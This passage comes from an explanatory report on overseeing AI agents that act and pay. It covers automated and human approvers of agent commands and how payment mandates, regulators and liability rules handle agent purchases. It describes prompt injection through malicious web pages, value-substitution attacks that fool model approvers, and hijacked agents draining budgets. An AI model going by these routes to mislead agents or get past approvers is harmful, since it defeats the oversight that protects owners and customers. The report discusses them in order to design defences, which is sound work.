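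A good card removes this cause of shared errors, but others remain. Models from different vendors learn from much of the same text, so they may find the same false details plausible. Even with the card, the models caught only 88% of attacks that replaced a visible value with another, because some models accepted plausible substitutes.

Anthropic's experiment makes it possible to check whether a person and a model make the same mistakes, because both judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The published totals imply the following breakdown:

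| | Model blocked | Model allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the model blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, where a second opinion would have been most useful. This is presumably because some commands were harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous. Requiring approval from both the model and a tester would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. A person who had less to review might catch more, but multiplying the two miss rates as if they were independent would be a mistake.

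Changing what the approver sees may matter more than changing the model. Anthropic's approver sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read. A malicious web page can therefore mislead the agent without reaching the approver, and the agent can't persuade the approver with its explanations. Anthropic found that including the hidden material made the approver worse at catching excessive actions. But Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models and found that adding the agent's explanation to the card made almost no difference.

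This separation also leaves the approver without some useful facts. If it sees the owner's instruction to pay the supplier and a tool call with an account number, but not the invoice or the supplier's contract, it can't know that the account belongs to a fraudster. Seeing the forged invoice would not help and might expose it to hidden instructions. The approver needs the account number the company already has on file, from a source the agent can't edit.

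### Which requests should a person see?

Some people see human approval as the last reliable safeguard, while others think frequent approval becomes a formality. The evidence supports both views, but for different kinds of request.

The case for human approval is strongest for occasional decisions where the person knows something the software doesn't. An owner may know that a supplier hasn't changed banks, or that a colleague still needs an old database. People also seem to engage more with some requests than with others. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, but only 3% of individual permission requests. In many of those cases, users probably preferred a different approach and hadn't noticed a danger, but the rejections suggest that people read the plans. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems,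 and describes its automated approver as "not a drop-in replacement" for careful review.

The case against approval prompts is strongest for routine commands in long sessions. Nobody has established a safe number of prompts, and the early results in Anthropic's experiment give reason not to look for one. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even before they had seen many prompts. Asking less often would have helped, but most testers would still have approved the dangerous command.

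Fixed rules and an automated approver can sensibly handle routine actions, leaving a person to decide the few that call for their own knowledge. At the small company, the owner might check one or two new supplier accounts a month, either against the contract or by calling a number they already have. For the production database, the administrator could approve the whole migration plan in advance, then approve the deletion after confirming with the people who use the data that they have moved. It would be better not to show people the automated approver's verdict before they decide, because they might rely on it and repeat its mistake.

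A company can also test its approvers by occasionally sending them a fake dangerous request that the gateway will never execute. If someone approves all ten they are sent, their chance of noticing one is probably below 26%, and the company should stop counting their approval as a safeguard.

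## How do payment networks and regulators treat purchases made by agents?

Payment networks are starting to accept a signed record of what a customer has allowed an agent to buy, instead of requiring a new check for every payment. Merchants and banks can then compare each purchase with that record. European law doesn't fit this arrangement well. Nobody has settled who pays when an agent stays within its limits but buys the wrong thing.

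### Two kinds of agent purchase

In a September 2026 speech, US Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller described two kinds of purchase, according to *Fed's Waller Eyes Agentic AI Commerce* (Daly, 2026). In an assisted purchase, the agent searches for products but the buyer stays in control. In a delegated purchase, the buyer authorises the agent to shop and pay, perhaps within limits, and the agent then works alone.

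Suppose someone wants a winter coat. An assisted agent finds three, and the customer picks one and approves the 200-euro payment in their banking app. Ordinary step-up verification works here because the customer is present and knows what they are buying. A delegated agent might instead have instructions to buy the coat if the price falls below 150 euros. If that happens at 3 a.m., the customer is asleep and can't approve the payment, and the coat may sell out before they wake up.

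### Signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to let agents, merchants and payment companies exchange proof of what a customer agreed to. According to *Introduction and Taxonomy*, an online guide to agent payments, Google's team wants to close the "authorisation gap" between a loose request and a specific transaction a bank can trust. The guide's example of a loose request is a flight under $600 that gets the customer home before Friday.

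The protocol's first version covered card payments and left bank transfers for later. So suppose that the small company's supplier takes cards and the company's agent has to pay the 4,800-euro invoice. If the owner is present, it works like this:

1. The agent asks the supplier's system for the invoice.
2. The supplier returns a cart, which lists the goods, the price and the payee, and signs it.
3. The owner sees the cart on a screen that the agent can't control. The owner's device signs an approval containing hashes of the cart and the payment details.
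4. The supplier and the card issuer receive the proof they need. The issuer also learns that an agent took part and that the customer was present, and it can still ask for a 3-D Secure challenge.

This is much like dynamic linking, except that the approval covers the goods as well as the amount and payee.

The supplier's signature is an improvement on an emailed invoice, because a fraudster who has copied the supplier's letterhead can't sign a cart in the supplier's name. The signature identifies who is requesting payment but doesn't establish that the company owes the money. A fraudster with a merchant account can still sign a cart in his own name, and the owner would have to notice that it wasn't the supplier's.

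If the owner won't be present, they sign an Intent Mandate in advance. It describes the intended purchase in ordinary language and has an expiry time. It can also restrict the merchants and products, or require that the purchase be refundable. For example, it might let the agent pay one supplier's invoices, up to 5,000 euros each, until the end of December. The owner decides whether the agent must ask them to confirm the final cart. The agent presents the mandate with the supplier's signed cart, and a supplier that doubts whether the cart fits the mandate can insist that the owner confirm it.

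The two cases differ in how much the customer's approval fixes. Dynamic linking ties the amount *a* and the payee *p* to the approved *a*₀ and *p*₀:

*a* = *a*₀ and *p* = *p*₀

A well-designed mandate for later purchases would accept any payment that meets four conditions:

*a* ≤ *A*, *p* ∈ *P*, *t* ≤ *T* and *S* + *a* ≤ *B*

*A* is the limit for one payment, *P* is the set of permitted payees, *t* is the time of the payment and *T* is the expiry time. *S* is the amount the agent has already spent, and *B* is the total budget.

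A hijacked agent can misspend at most the remaining budget, and only with approved payees. If the only approved payee is the real supplier, a fraudster who isn't the supplier gets nothing, although the agent may still order goods the company doesn't need. But if the agent can pay any shop that takes cards, a fraudster can open a shop and take the whole remaining budget. For payments, the list of approved payees is therefore often more important than the spending limit.

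Instructions in ordinary language are harder to enforce than numeric limits. Software can easily compare 4,800 with 5,000, but deciding whether a coat is "warm enough for Norway" takes judgement. Neither the agent nor the merchant is an ideal judge, because the agent may have misunderstood the request and the merchant wants to make the sale.

### What Visa, Mastercard and EMVCo add

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, mainly helps merchants tell customers' agents from unwanted bots. The agent signs its requests to the merchant's website, and the merchant checks the signature against a public key that Visa has listed for that agent. A valid signature shows that Visa recognises the agent, but it does not show that the customer wanted the specific item being bought.

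Mastercard addresses that second point with Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google and announced on 5 March 2026. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* describes it as an open-source framework that should help establish whether the customer authorised a purchase, whether the agent followed its instructions and whether anyone can prove this later. Mastercard says customers used to show what they wanted by tapping a card or clicking "buy", but that simple sign is lost when an agent buys for them.

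Verifiable Intent is compatible with AP2 and covers both kinds of purchase, according to The Paypers, a payments news site. If the customer is present, it confirms that they approved the cart and the payment. If the agent is working more independently, the merchant receives enough information to decide whether to ask for further confirmation. This is a form of step-up verification in which the merchant can consider the customer's instructions as well as the usual signs of fraud.

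A signed mandate doesn't record how much the agent has spent, because its contents don't change after the customer signs it. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a customer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. After three purchases of $70, a fourth for $100 would exceed the budget by $10, even though the card is valid, the merchant has done nothing wrong and the purchase looks ordinary.

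EMVCo's draft framework of 1 September 2026 proposes "Intent Services" to solve this problem. These would let the parties to a payment register, look up and update a customer's instructions before, during and after a purchase. EMVCo intends the services for recurring purchases, cumulative budgets and events after a sale, and sees them as a complement to signed proofs such as Verifiable Intent.

A shared record still has to handle simultaneous purchases and refunds. Suppose the grocery agent has spent $230 of its $300 budget, and two shops check the record at the same moment for purchases of $70 each. Both see that $70 remains and accept, so the total reaches $370. To prevent this, the service would have to reserve the money when the first shop checks, then release it if the sale fell through. It would also need a rule on whether a refund restores the budget.

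Spending limits also raise a privacy problem, because a merchant that can see a customer's limit learns the most the customer would pay and can set its price accordingly. Ideally, merchants should learn only whether a purchase fits the budget.

| Scheme | What it mainly establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Payments Protocol | What the customer approved, either a cart or a set of limits | Whether a purchase fits instructions in ordinary language |
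| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Which agent is visiting the merchant | Whether the customer wanted the purchase |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | Whether the purchase matches what the customer authorised | Who pays if the authorised purchase was a mistake |
| EMVCo's Intent Services | Whether the customer's permission is still active and how much of it remains | Who would run the service, and who would have to use it |

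The EMVCo framework is the least mature of these. Its consultation closed on 30 September, and no company has to adopt it. EMVCo may later add ways to identify agents and flag their payments, and the work could lead to changes in 3-D Secure.

### Why European law is a problem

SCA assumes that the payer is there to authenticate the payment. In an assisted purchase, the customer can do this by approving the final cart in the usual way. Delegated purchases are harder. The customer could go through SCA when signing the mandate, but dynamic linking needs a payee, and the agent may not have chosen a shop yet. When the amount is unknown, as with a hotel stay, the customer can approve a maximum, but the law seems to have no equivalent for an unknown payee.

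One apparent way around this is to treat the purchase as a merchant-initiated transaction, a payment that the merchant collects under an earlier agreement, such as a monthly subscription. These payments don't need SCA each time. The two kinds of purchase look similar because the customer is absent in both.

Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, argues that it fails under the planned Payment Services Regulation. The argument rests on the first-reading position that the Council of the EU adopted on 29 October 2026:

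- **The customer triggers the payment.** The test is who initiates it, and a customer who tells an agent to "buy me this" has done so.
- **The mandate goes to the wrong party.** Article 3(67) requires the payer to give the mandate to the payee, under an agreement between the two. A customer who uses an agent typically gives the mandate to the agent.
- **The customer is involved.** Article 91(2) lifts SCA only for payments made "without any interaction or involvement of the payer".

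The first point is open to challenge when the agent waits for a condition. If a customer asks in October for a coat under 150 euros and the agent buys one in December, the agent arguably triggered the payment. But the exemption still wouldn't apply, because the customer has no mandate with the shop. The second point is therefore the most persuasive, though it is one practitioner's reading of a text that no court has interpreted.

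The merchant also cannot solve the problem by labelling the payment differently. 3-D Secure lets a merchant send a request without the customer present, and one of the available codes means "Other payment". Berryman points out that this code records only the merchant's claim about the payment, and that this claim is not the legal test.

The remaining option is a standing mandate to the merchant itself. Under Article 91(3), the customer would go through SCA when setting up the mandate, if they did so remotely and their payment provider was involved. The merchant could then collect later payments without a new check. This would work rather well for the small company, because the owner could authenticate once for each regular supplier, and a fraudster with a forged invoice would have no mandate to collect under. But it is of little use to a customer who wants an agent to search every shop for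 the cheapest coat, because they would need a mandate with the shop before the agent had found it.

Berryman's argument rules out only one way to avoid SCA. Banks could still use the general exemptions. The 4,800-euro invoice is too large for the low-risk exemption, but the bank may let it through without SCA if the supplier is on the company's list of trusted payees. The bank decides whether to apply that exemption, so an agent can't count on it.

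The regulation was not yet law on 5 December 2026 because Parliament had not held its final vote. The definition of a merchant-initiated transaction has stayed the same in substance since the earlier compromise text, according to Berryman, so a late change seems unlikely. The current directive doesn't define the term. Berryman also asks banks whether they already receive agents' purchases labelled as merchant-initiated. If they do, some companies may have to redesign their payments before the new rules apply.

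### What British and American regulators say

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has moved towards special rules for agents in the past year. In March 2026 it said it would consider whether payments regulation needed to change, according to Payment Expert's *FCA eyes rule change as agentic AI comes to payments* (2026). By October it was planning a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, as PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports.

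In late November the regulator published FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, describes what firms should work out before customers' agents start contacting them:

- how to establish that they are dealing with an agent
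- what the customer has consented to
- what the agent may do
- how the customer can get help if something goes wrong

Firms should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent orders or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so. A firm and its senior managers remain responsible for complying with the rules even if another company supplied the AI system. A week later, the FCA also stressed that agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

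These are sensible questions, but the guidance leaves most of the answers to each bank. A cautious bank might refuse all payments by agents, but some customers may then give an agent their own login details. The agent would look like an ordinary customer to the bank, which would have no mandate to check and no record of the agent's limits. It may be safer to accept agents that identify themselves and keep their limits low.

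The FCA also reminded technology companies that they may need authorisation, for instance if their agents provide payment services or financial advice. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that calling a business a technology provider doesn't remove that requirement. A regulator has much more power over an agent's developer when the developer needs a licence.

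In the United States, Waller's remarks described the problem but created no new duties. Waller said that a bank used to need proof that a buyer was an authorised payer, and will now need proof that the agent has authority to pay on the buyer's behalf. Daly reports that Waller called for new authentication methods to provide this proof, and for standards that let agents carry proof of identity and consent, along with payment credentials, through the whole purchase.

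Banks will still need to authenticate the buyer. A mandate signed by a thief does not show that the customer consented, so the strongest identity check should now take place when the customer grants the agent its authority. A thief who gets past that check could make many purchases.

Waller expects purchases between businesses to suit delegated agents, because they often recur and already follow rules such as approved supplier lists and budget limits. The small company's invoice is this kind of purchase. But business payments tend to be larger, and agents would have to handle bank transfers and instant payments as well as cards. The card networks' schemes don't cover those other methods, so a company could have good records of its agent's card purchases but no records of the much larger transfers it makes.

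Waller also said that each platform might develop its own standards. Shared standards could help smaller merchants and payment providers compete. They would also help customers, who shouldn't have to recreate every limit when they change agents, or wonder whether the old agent can still spend.

### Who pays when the agent buys the wrong thing?

How payment law treats a payment depends mostly on whether the customer authorised it. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* explains that this test is a poor fit for AI agents because a customer may give an agent a goal, such as avoiding late fees, and leave the individual decisions to it. An agent might pay a bill early to avoid a fee and leave the account without enough money for the rent. The customer authorised the agent to pay bills but would not have approved this payment.

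The likely outcome depends on what went wrong:

| What happened | Likely treatment | What is undecided |
|---|---|---|
| A thief signed the mandate | Unauthorised, so the customer has a strong claim to a refund | Whether a bank can treat a valid signature as proof of consent |
| The agent spent more than its limit | Probably unauthorised | Whether the bank, the merchant or the agent's developer bears the cost |
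| The agent bought the wrong thing within its limits | Probably authorised, so the customer has to return it or complain to the developer | Whether the developer owes the customer anything |
| A fraudster misled the agent within its limits | Similar to payer manipulation | Whether deceiving an agent counts as deceiving its owner |

An agent that buys the wrong coat may do little harm, because consumers in the EU can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days. But that right doesn't cover a flight or a hotel room for particular dates, and companies don't have it. An agent may meet every condition in its mandate and still book a non-refundable flight for the wrong Friday.

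The law firm Freshfields (2026) suggests that if a fraudster's website misleads an agent into sending money, British regulators might follow the existing rules on customers who are tricked into making bank transfers. Those rules require the sending bank to reimburse the consumer in most cases, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. Freshfields warns that banks' total losses could be large because agents can make many payments quickly, and advises banks to consider sharing the risk with agent developers by contract.

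That analogy would protect consumers, but it wouldn't make the developer liable unless the banks had negotiated a contract that did. Developers can do the most to make an agent resist manipulation and understand its instructions. A bank can check whether a payment exceeds 5,000 euros, but it can't tell why the agent chose Friday the 12th. It would make sense for banks and merchants to pay when they accept a purchase that breaks a limit they could have checked, and for developers to pay when their agent clearly misreads an instruction.

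The main objection is that customers would sometimes blame the agent for purchases they simply regretted. A record of the original instruction would settle many of these disputes, but not those where the instruction was vague. If someone asks for "a nice hotel near the station" and dislikes the one the agent books, there seems to be little reason for anyone else to pay.

The way an agent pays also affects whether the customer can get the money back. Some companies are developing new payment routes, including ones based on cryptocurrency, that may cost less than cards but lack the same protections. An agent told to find the lowest price may choose such a route without the customer realising they have given up those protections. A mandate should therefore also specify which payment methods the agent may use.

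Regulators know that liability for agents' purchases is unsettled. In a speech quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon, a British regulator said the biggest issues include consent for multiple transactions, settling disputes, and liability for mistaken or fraudulent transactions. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* asked merchants who should pay when a customer disputes a £2,000 agent purchase, and it also calls the question unresolved. Until there are rules, the answer will depend largely on contracts, and few customers will read them.

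### What the industry kept and what it changed

The schemes follow the payments industry's practice of binding an approval to specific details, and extend it to goods and budgets. They also keep much better records of consent. An ordinary card payment shows that the customer approved 200 euros to a shop, whereas a mandate can show that the customer asked for a medium-sized waterproof coat for less than 200 euros.

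The industry no longer expects customers to be available to confirm every payment that looks doubtful. The regulator quoted by Burges Salmon thought it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human for all of an agent's actions. There is a precedent in subscriptions, which have long worked without a new check each month. But a subscriber knows who will collect the money, while a delegated agent may choose the payee itself, and European law does not readily allow payments without a new check in that case.

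It also removes a safeguard, because a fraudster who deceives a customer's agent no longer needs the customer's approval. Protection then depends on the limits and on how well merchants and banks enforce them. That is probably good enough for a list of regular suppliers with a monthly budget, and may well be better than an owner who approves every invoice without reading it. For purchases from any shop on the internet, a fresh confirmation still seems worthwhile whenever the payee is new and the loss would be significant.

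There is little evidence yet of how these schemes perform. There is also no reliable count of agents' purchases, partly because card payments have no common marker for them. Surveys instead measure what consumers say they would let an agent do. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments. Willingness may also depend on the purchase, since someone who would trust an agent with a $70 grocery order may not trust it with a holiday.
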